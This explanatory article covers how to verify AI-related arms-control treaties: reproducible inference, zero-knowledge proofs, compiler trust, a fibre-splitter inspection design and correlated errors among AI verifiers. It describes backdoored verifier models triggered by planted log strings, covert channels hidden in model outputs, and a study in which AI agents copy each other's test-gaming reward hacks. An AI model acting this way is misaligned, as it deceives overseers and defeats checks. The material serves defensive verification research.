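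To keep the cost down, the inspector would rerun a random sample. Cankaya considers a host that misreports 0.1 percent of its records and an inspector who reruns 3,200 requests a day, each about 6,000 tokens long. The chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − 0.001)³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96 percent

For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that the basic arithmetic would take about three large server processors. Imitating the chip would take at least ten times as many, which is still affordable.

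That 96 percent figure holds only if the 3,200 sampled requests are independent, but they come from 50 batches of 64, and a hidden job affects a whole batch at once. The inspector has in effect drawn only 50 samples, so if the host tampers with 0.1 percent of its batches, the chance of detection is about 5 percent. The inspector should instead pick one request from each of many batches, although reproducing a request's output bit for bit still requires knowing the size of its batch.

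### When the bits only nearly match

If the parties cannot agree on identical software, or the inspector does not know enough about the host's setup, they can use DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues that allows for small differences and measures them. Both sides must use the same seed, and the inspector must have the weights.

For each possible next token *i*, the model produces a score *ℓᵢ*. The software adds random noise *T* × *gᵢ*, where the seed determines *gᵢ* and the setting *T* controls how much chance matters, and picks the token with the highest total. The inspector recomputes these totals and calculates

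*δ* = (highest total) − (total for the token the host reported)

If the host reported the inspector's top token, *δ* is zero. Suppose instead that the host reported "compliant", and the inspector's totals are 4.10 for "compliant" and 4.12 for "violation". Then *δ* is 0.02, which rounding might explain. If the total for "compliant" were 1.00, *δ* would be 3.12, which rounding would be unlikely to explain.

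In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. By averaging *δ* over 300 tokens, they could detect almost perfectly when someone had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. With one model on mismatched hardware, they could not reliably use the average to distinguish a *T* of 1.1 from 1.0.

These averages are useful for checking a data centre's traffic, where a dishonest setup affects every answer, but a one-word verdict gives the inspector nothing to average. The parties could still agree in advance to check *δ* for that word and count a near-tie as "unsure", one of the four answers Rowstron's auditor can give.

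Accepting near matches also allows hidden messages. If the inspector accepts either of two tokens whenever they are almost tied, whoever runs the model can use the choice to send a bit, much like the seismic station with two keys in Simmons's example. Requiring exact repetition closes this channel because each input has only one valid output. It doesn't stop a model trained to hide secrets in its wording, because rerunning the model would produce the same wording.

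### Proving a verdict on secret evidence

Repetition has a serious drawback for arms control because the inspector can't rerun the model without the evidence. EigenAI handles private requests by decrypting them only inside enclaves, so the parties must again trust the chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem. The host runs the model once on its own machine and proves, without revealing the file, that the agreed model gave the reported verdict on a file the host had already committed to.

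The proof has to cover billions of multiplications, but the inspector doesn't repeat them. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the main tool, sumcheck, which confirms a huge sum in a few short rounds. Suppose the host has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. The formula

*f*(*x*, *y*) = 3 − *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy*

gives those four numbers when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The check then works like this:

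1. The host adds the formulas for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and sends the result, *g*(*x*) = 8 + *x*. The inspector confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 8 + 9 = 17.
2. The inspector picks a random *x*, say 4, for which *g*(4) = 12. The host sends *h*(*y*) = *f*(4, *y*) = 14*y* − 1, and the inspector confirms that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = −1 + 13 = 12.
3. The inspector picks a random *y*, say 10, for which *h*(10) = 139. The host opens its commitment just far enough to show that *f*(4, 10) really is 139.

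A host that claimed 18 would have to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line gives a wrong value at nearly every *x* the inspector might pick. The host must then defend that wrong value in the next step, and the last comparison almost certainly fails.

Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms needs about 30 rounds. Real systems do arithmetic modulo a large prime and choose random values from a very large range. They replace the inspector's choices with values computed from a hash, so the host can produce the whole proof alone. For operations other than adding and multiplying, they use tables of permitted input-output pairs, and the host proves that every pair it used is in the table.

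In 2024 a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2,000-token reply would therefore take about 18 days to prove. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every new token, but newer systems can prove a whole reply at once.

Two systems from late 2026 are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves all 64 layers of a 32-billion-parameter model over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which handles a model with 401 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active for each token. Anthropic mentions checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development as a possible use.

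| System | Model | Tokens processed per second of proving | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | no |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | no |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 111 | yes |

The systems ran on different chips and prove somewhat different things, so the table is more useful for showing progress than for ranking them. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers only the one token that follows a 1,024-token passage. That suits a one-word verdict, but 1,024 tokens can hold very little evidence. Solberg tested passages of up to 16,384 tokens, and the longest took 398 seconds.

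Proving a computation with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. No government would accept that overhead for all the work in a data centre, but it is bearable for a verifier. If a verifier read a million tokens of code in separate pieces, proving its answers on one GPU would take a little over six hours at Sable's speed for 4,096 tokens. Checking a proof for the 32-billion-parameter model takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

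Like Karim's software, both systems prove the computation of an integer version of the model. Solberg's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at only 86 percent of positions. Solberg's versions of two newer models scored within 2 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, which suggests that many of the changed tokens were harmless alternatives, though a treaty verifier would still need its own tests.

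The new systems also don't hide quite what a treaty needs hidden. FlashProve is for a company that keeps its weights secret and a customer who knows the prompt. In a treaty, both governments know the verifier's weights, but the evidence in the prompt is secret. Zero-knowledge methods can hide either the weights or the evidence, but a treaty would need a version built and tested to hide the evidence. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and they reveal some of the model's intermediate values to whoever checks them.

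Finally, the inspector must trust the program that checks the proof. FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that their protocol is sound, but only tested the programs that carry it out, according to Solberg. Each side could write its own checker, as with proof kernels.

### What a matching answer leaves open

A host that has hidden a backdoor in the verifier model can get a false "compliant" verdict by putting the trigger string in a log file. If the inspector reruns the model on its own machines with its own copy of the weights, the output will match bit for bit. A zero-knowledge proof of the verdict would also be valid. Neither check detects the fraud, because the backdoor is part of the agreed computation.

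Repeating the computation also reproduces the effect of an instruction planted in the evidence, or of an ordinary error. If the verifier mistakes a weapons program for a weather model, it will do so on both sides' machines. Repetition would also not fix the instability in Rowstron's audits. Identical inputs would give identical answers, but a slightly different question could still reverse a borderline verdict.

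A zero-knowledge proof about a false log would also be valid, so neither method shows that the evidence is genuine.

Repeating the computation means the inspector no longer has to worry that someone edited the output, swapped the weights or used a rigged chip at the host's site. The weights themselves, the agreed software and the evidence remain in the trusted computing base.

### Repeating the training run

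An inspector who repeated the training would learn where the weights came from. If two governments trained a verifier together, repeating the run would also show that nobody had altered the weights afterwards.

Training is harder to repeat than inference because it also works backwards through the model to adjust the weights. Some fast programs for this step add numbers in whatever order the threads finish. Cankaya notes that repeatable alternatives exist and that developers of leading models already prefer them. After switching to an older attention program and fixing how the chips exchange data, LMSYS ran the same reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model twice and got identical training curves. Matching hashes of the final weights would be stronger evidence, and a treaty would require them.

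A full rerun costs about as much computing as the original. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads, and the backward step takes about twice as many again, which makes six in total. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 5 × 10²² operations

If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the run takes about 33,000 chip-hours and costs about $67,000. A run with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens would cost about $17 million. These rough figures exclude failed runs and staff, but a nuclear power could afford either run.

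The inspector could save time by having the host keep copies of the weights at, say, 1,000 points during training. Machines could then rerun all the stretches between those points in parallel. Rerunning only a random sample is riskier. If the host tampered with a single stretch and the inspector reran 50, the inspector would have a 5 percent chance of catching it.

Proving a training run without revealing the data is still far too expensive. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as running the step. At that ratio, proving the $67,000 run would cost about $67 million.

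*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of this computation. According to Xia and colleagues, it proves only that the finished model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs the auditor chooses, so the length of the training doesn't matter. The reported times are sums of measurements of separate operations on artificial data. The bigger problem for a treaty is that a rigged model would pass, because it performs well on every input that doesn't contain its trigger.

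### Thompson's compiler

Even a training run that both sides can repeat depends on the tools that carry it out. One such tool is the compiler, which translates readable source code into machine code. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained the danger by describing a compiler with two secret additions. The first inserts a back door when the compiler translates the program that checks passwords. The second inserts both additions when the compiler translates a new copy of itself.

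The attacker can now delete the additions from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads the source finds nothing wrong, but the existing compiler puts the additions into every new version of itself. Inspecting source code is therefore not enough, however careful the inspector is.

Two governments could read every line of their training program and still get rigged weights if the compiler or a library altered what the program did. If both used the same tools, their weights would be rigged in the same way and the hashes would match. This is a realistic worry because Nvidia's main library for matrix multiplication is proprietary. An AI model that screens training data could also introduce a hidden fault. If someone had rigged it to let through documents that plant the same fault in the next model, the fault could persist across generations without appearing in any code.

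David A. Wheeler's reply to Thompson is called diverse double-compiling. The inspector has the source code of a suspect compiler, *A*, and an unrelated second compiler, *B*. The inspector first uses *B* to translate *A*'s source into a new compiler, *A*₁. *A*₁ should behave as *A*'s source specifies, although its machine code differs from *A*'s because *B* translates differently. The inspector then uses *A*₁ to translate *A*'s source again and gets *A*₂. If *A* was faithfully compiled from its own source, *A*₂ should match it bit for bit. If *A* contains Thompson's additions, the two will differ.

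Compiler *B* only has to be free of the additions that affect *A*, which is plausible if a rival wrote it. Wheeler demonstrated the method on a small compiler in 2005 and later on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers.

Two governments could try the same thing with training, each using its own compiler and chips and then comparing the final weights. A hidden alteration would have to be in both sets of tools to escape notice. But the comparison works only if the different tools produce identical bits, and in ordinary training they don't. Cankaya, for example, had to imitate a compiler that merged a multiplication with an addition, so that the chip rounded once instead of twice. A different compiler might not merge them.

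Integer arithmetic would remove the obstacle, and Karim got matching bits from different processors, but only when running a trained model. Cankaya's emulator could be the second set of tools if someone extended it to training. It would catch a GPU that secretly altered some results, unless an ordinary processor from another maker produced the same false numbers. But a false entry in the table of exponentials would go undetected, because Cankaya copied that table from the GPU. An inspector could find such an entry by comparing the table with correct values, since the GPU's normal approximations differ from them only in the last one or two binary digits.

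## Dividing the work between a capable model and simple trusted parts

Engineers can keep the equipment around a large model simple, even though they can't make the model itself simple. In such designs, the model reads and judges the evidence, while small devices that people can fully examine control what enters and leaves the model. Rowstron's auditor, with its four permitted answers, is one example, but it depends on an enclave. Naci Cankaya, who built the emulator that reproduces the rounding of Nvidia chips, has proposed a system for whole data centres that doesn't use enclaves. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* reached version 0.2 in 2026 and is still a working draft, in which Cankaya asks readers to find mistakes.

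### One request, from the fibre to the verdict

Suppose an engineer in the host country sends a question to an AI model in a monitored data centre. The question arrives as pulses of light in a glass fibre. Before it reaches the model, a splitter divides the light, sending one copy to the model and the other to a device that the inspector supplied. The model's answer passes the same point on its way out.

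The simplest splitter is two fibres with their glass cores fused together, so it has no electronics for anyone to rig. A retelling for general readers calls the design the "Glass Perimeter" because the boundary between the two parties is made of glass.

The inspector's device cuts the traffic into slices, computes a hash of each slice and sends out the hashes. It has fixed circuits and no software. The hashes leave on a fibre with its own splitter, so the host also gets a copy. The host computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and confirms that the device is sending nothing else.

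The timing or colour of the light could still carry a message, so the host's equipment receives the hashes and retransmits them with its own timing. Another splitter lets the inspector's device compare what it sent with what the host forwarded. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) works out this part in detail. It adds a device that overwrites the free fields in each packet with random numbers the two sides generate together.

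The host keeps the original data and writes a manifest, a list of what each group of slices contains. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the text of requests and answers adds about 0.01 percent to the cost of running the model.

Some time later, the inspector picks slices at random and sends a challenge over a one-way link into a sealed room inside the data centre. The host must supply the data behind those hashes, the manifest entries and the settings it used, such as the chip type and batch size. The room holds at least three separate sets of computers: one that the host trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one from a third party. Each set does the same work:

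1. It hashes the data and confirms that the result matches the challenge.
2. It puts the original request and answer back together and checks them against the manifest.
3. It runs the model again and confirms that the answer matches bit for bit.
4. It judges whether the request broke the treaty, using an AI model if the rule is about purpose.

The room releases a result only if the sets of computers agree. If they find nothing wrong, the result is by default just the list of hashes they checked. If they find a violation, the result can identify the suspicious data by its hashes.

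Both sides inspect only the parts that contain no logic, which are the splitters, one-way links and enclosures. If a proper examination would destroy a splitter, inspectors can swap in another and take the first to a laboratory. Each part with a processor belongs to one side, and the other side doesn't have to trust it.

The hashing device cuts the traffic at arbitrary points, so a slice may hold the end of one answer and the beginning of another. One hash per message would be more convenient for the inspector, but the device would then need circuits to interpret message formats, which would give both sides more to examine and an attacker more to exploit. Cankaya therefore leaves the task of finding message boundaries to the sealed room, and the inspector uses the manifest to work out which slices to request. The host gains nothing by writing a false manifest, because the computers in the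 room check it against the data.

The inspector can also recheck old records with newer software for as long as the treaty requires the host to keep them, so a host that cheats today would have to avoid detection by inspection models that haven't been built yet.

The design covers only data centres the inspector knows about. It also needs continuous physical monitoring of the building, so that nothing can communicate with the outside except through the splitters.

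### Why the design avoids jointly trusted chips

Other researchers hope to build a processor that both governments can trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching one to each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor's design would be completely open, so every party could examine it. It could also block forbidden computations, whereas Cankaya's design can only detect them afterwards.

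In a draft, Cankaya urges researchers to give such chips a much lower priority, citing the long failure to build trusted electronics for warhead inspection and the danger of altered chips. Cankaya and colleagues also cite a survey of ways to check a chip during design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

Another problem with enclaves is that anyone who relies on an enclave's statements must also rely on the chip's maker. The maker is the root of trust because it vouches for the secret key that signs those statements.

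If the United States inspected a Chinese data centre full of American chips, China would worry that the maker had given Washington a way into the enclave. The United States would worry that Chinese engineers had extracted a key from one of the thousands of chips they held and could sign false statements. If the chips were Chinese, the United States would have even less reason to believe the signatures, because the maker could sign anything Beijing wanted.

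The security record supports these worries. Baker and colleagues report that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's enclaves and related technology. In 2020, a graduate student using a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Such flaws usually cannot be repaired in a finished chip. Replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, by Baker and colleagues' figures.

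Checks built into chips may still be possible, and they would show what a chip computed more directly than any outside device. But they would need major effort and perhaps a new generation of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were also unsure whether existing enclaves could resist a well-funded government. They estimated that developing a data centre both sides could trust would take one to six years.

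Cankaya's design is therefore the better choice for a treaty that has to work soon, but it replaces one hard problem inside the chip with many smaller ones in the building around it.

### Withholding the answer from the powerful machine

Giving each side its own computers doesn't make those computers secure, because rerunning a large model takes fast, complicated chips that no government can fully examine, even if it bought them itself. Cankaya addresses this by pairing each powerful machine, the executor, with a small trusted device, the instructor.

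Suppose the host claims that its model gave a particular 300-word answer to a request. The instructor passes the model and the request to the executor but withholds the answer. The executor runs the model and returns the output, which the instructor compares with the claimed answer. If the executor were rigged and had the claimed answer, it could return that answer without running the model and pass every check. When the answer is withheld, the only practical way for the executor to produce a match is to do the computation.

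The instructor only has to compare bits, manage memory and check that both sides have signed a program before it runs. Engineers can formally verify a device that simple. TrustGuard, an earlier research system, divided the work in a similar way. It used a small device to repeat an untrusted processor's arithmetic before letting any output leave. The description of the device's circuits is only 3,543 lines long.

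This split protects the recomputation much better than it protects the judgement. The verdict is a single word, and the host has made no earlier claim about it that the instructor could withhold. A rigged executor that always returned "compliant" would nearly always be right. Instructors could guard against this by comparing the judging model's intermediate numbers across executors from different makers, but then every executor would have to run the same judging model.

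### What exists and what is still a proposal

| Part of the design | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Devices that copy network traffic | In commercial use, for example at the Frankfurt stock exchange |
| Device that removes hidden messages from packet headers and timing | University prototype on a programmable switch, but no version with fixed circuits |
| Hashing device that needs no jointly trusted processor | Design and a slow software simulation |
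| Bit-exact re-execution on a different processor | Working emulator for a 4-billion-parameter model |
| Sealed room with each side's own computers | Proposal |
| AI judges that resist a hostile host | Open research problem |

The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,600 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues cite other equipment that already processes traffic at close to that speed. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

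The design requires answers to match exactly when the inspector re-executes the work. If the inspector accepted near matches, a data centre with 200,000 chips could hide up to an estimated 40 megabits per second in its answers, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

### Two AI judges instead of one

In the sealed room, each side could run the same AI judge. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two countries might design such a model together. Their "Evaluations Bot" would test each country's AI systems without revealing their secrets. They expect joint design to assure both sides that the model has no backdoor. That seems optimistic, because Balcells Obeso and colleagues got harmful training data past a monitor. If both sides run the same model, matching verdicts rule out a rigged machine on one side, but the second verdict does not improve the judgement.

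Alternatively, each side could bring a different AI, so that one might catch what the other misses. Cankaya's draft leaves the choice of judging software open.

Suppose each of two AI verifiers misses 5 percent of violations and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of honest cases, and their errors are independent. If an alarm from either one counts, a violation escapes only when both miss it:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent

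An honest case passes only when neither raises an alarm, so the false alarm rate is

1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0396, or 3.96 percent

The second verifier cuts missed violations by a factor of 20 but almost doubles false alarms. If an alarm counted only when both verifiers raised it, the pair would miss 9.75 percent of violations and raise false alarms in 0.04 percent of honest cases.

A false-alarm rate of 3.96 percent is a serious problem for a system that checks thousands of requests a day. The rule of three applies to a run of checks without an alarm, and these verifiers would almost never get through 3,000 honest requests without raising one. If 0.1 percent of requests broke the treaty, 3,000 checks a day would produce about 3 true alarms and 119 false ones, so about one alarm in 41 would be genuine.

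The 0.25 percent figure also assumes that both verifiers are honest. A government that breaks the treaty is unlikely to supply a verifier that reports the violation, so the chance of missing it would go back to 5 percent, the rate for the inspector's verifier alone. The host's verifier is more useful for catching violations its government doesn't know about, such as those of a private company. If the government itself is dishonest, only the third party's verifier improves the chance of detection beyond what the inspector's provides.

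### Different models, the same mistakes

Two honest verifiers from different companies may still fail on the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both are wrong. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both err in a share of cases equal to

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

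When *ρ* is 0, only the first term remains, giving the 0.25 percent above. The table shows the formula's results for the same two verifiers, assuming that their false alarms are correlated to the same degree.

| Correlation between errors | Violations missed by both | Honest cases with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 3.96% |
| 0.26 | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| 0.39 | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.77 | 3.9% | 2.5% |
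| 1 | 5% | 2% |

The three middle values come from recent measurements. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with public weights on true and false statements, reading each model's judgement from its internal signals. The average correlation between models was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. Yet choosing a different family hardly reduced shared errors. With one way of reading the signals, both models in a pair accepted the same false statement 9.8 percent of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9 percent when they didn't. With another, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Accuracy varied so much between models that it affected shared errors more than family did. A government choosing a second verifier should therefore give accuracy priority over foreign origin.

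The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested nine models from seven American, Chinese and French companies. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. The number of independent votes that *n* correlated judges are worth is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

which for nine judges gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2. More judges would barely help, because the formula never exceeds 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. The "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of an unclear sentence. Questions about the purpose of a computation could be just as unclear.

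*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the highest figure, 0.77, as the average for forecasts by models from three American companies, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The 0.77 is based on how far each forecast was off, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two figures. But the gap between models and humans suggests that two human inspectors may be better at catching each other's mistakes than two AI models are.

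The problem could get worse as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same one of the three wrong options 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even if they came from different companies. More accurate models also make fewer mistakes, so shared errors could still become rarer overall.

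A large panel of models can be less safe than the correlations between pairs of its members suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, whereas the rate predicted from pairwise correlations was slightly over 2 percent. The 5.2 percent figure rests on only 17 problems, but even the low end of its confidence interval, 3 percent, is above the prediction.

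Voting doesn't solve this either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. A treaty could try to take advantage of this by letting any single verifier trigger an alarm, but 15 independent verifiers, each with a 2 percent false alarm rate, would raise at least one alarm in 26 percent of cases where the party was complying.

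None of these studies used treaty evidence or questions from anyone trying to deceive the models. The parties would have to measure the correlation between their own verifiers, which is difficult when they know of few real violations.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial solution that doesn't need known answers. The inspector gives each verifier two opposite statements separately, such as "this job trained a model" and "this job did not train a model". A verifier that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if two verifiers each accept both, they share an error, even if nobody knows which statement is true. In their tests on models' written answers, this method revealed between 30 and 78 percent of shared errors, depending on the dataset. In the remaining shared errors, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which the method can't distinguish from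 both being right.

### AI agents that copy one another's cheating

Verifiers that normally make independent errors could start making the same ones if they see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent broke the rule. In teams with a shared record, 94 percent of agents broke it after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work.

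Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two.

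The results vary greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. The agents were also doing the work themselves, while a treaty verifier judges the work of others. The AI reviewer, which is the closest match to a verifier, did its job almost perfectly.

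The experiments still support two precautions. Each verifier should commit to its verdict before it sees any other verifier's, which the parties can enforce with hashes, and each case should go to a fresh copy of the model. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated, close to the 32 percent among agents that had started with an empty record.

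### Disputed verdicts and faults that look like accidents

An audit in the sealed room can fail in three ways. If the host cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the host may have lied about the computation, but someone may also have recorded the wrong settings or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the sets of computers reach different verdicts, the room releases no verdict and an investigation follows. Cankaya's draft leaves open what that investigation would involve.

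Using failure records from the training of Meta's Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 data-centre chips would suffer about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. If inspectors treated every interrupted answer as a violation, the false accusations would soon end the treaty.

Errors that silently change a result are much rarer. Baker and colleagues cite two estimates, the higher of which is about 30 memory errors per billion hours of device operation, or about one a week in a data centre with 200,000 chips. That data centre might answer 17 billion requests a day, so an inspector who reran a few thousand of them would almost never find one that a memory error had altered. A mismatch is therefore much more likely to come from wrong settings, faulty software or a false record.

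Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults, above which suspicion begins. The limit must also apply to the inspector, because a verifier that fails on purpose can pass its owner one bit of information each time. Suppose honest mistakes cause an average of four mismatches a month, and the parties investigate if there are more than ten. If the mismatches occur independently, an honest host has about a 0.3 percent chance of exceeding the limit in any month and a 29 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten years. If cheating adds an average of four more mismatches a month, the chance rises to 18 percent in any month and 91 percent within a year. The parties would need trials to measure the honest rate before they could set the limit.

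Disputes about what the data mean are harder to settle. The two sides can agree on every bit of a program and still disagree about whether it was for weapons work. One reader of the draft argued that the verifiers' false alarm rate limits what any investigation can establish. That is a strong objection at 119 false alarms a day. The parties could reduce the number by sending every alarm to the third party's computers first, but the verifiers' errors are correlated, so the third verifier would repeat some of them.

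Baker and colleagues set out steps for handling findings that stay ambiguous. The inspector first asks for an explanation, preferably through a permanent commission like those in earlier arms control treaties. It can then examine the suspicious site more closely, for example by sampling more of its records. After that, the parties could let the tests reveal more than a one-word verdict, or have people read the evidence, starting with the host's own employees. In an emergency, the inspector could demand that the host switch off some of its computers during the investigation. As a last resort, the inspector's own staff would read the host's code, and the host would lose the secrecy that the splitters and the sealed room were meant to protect.
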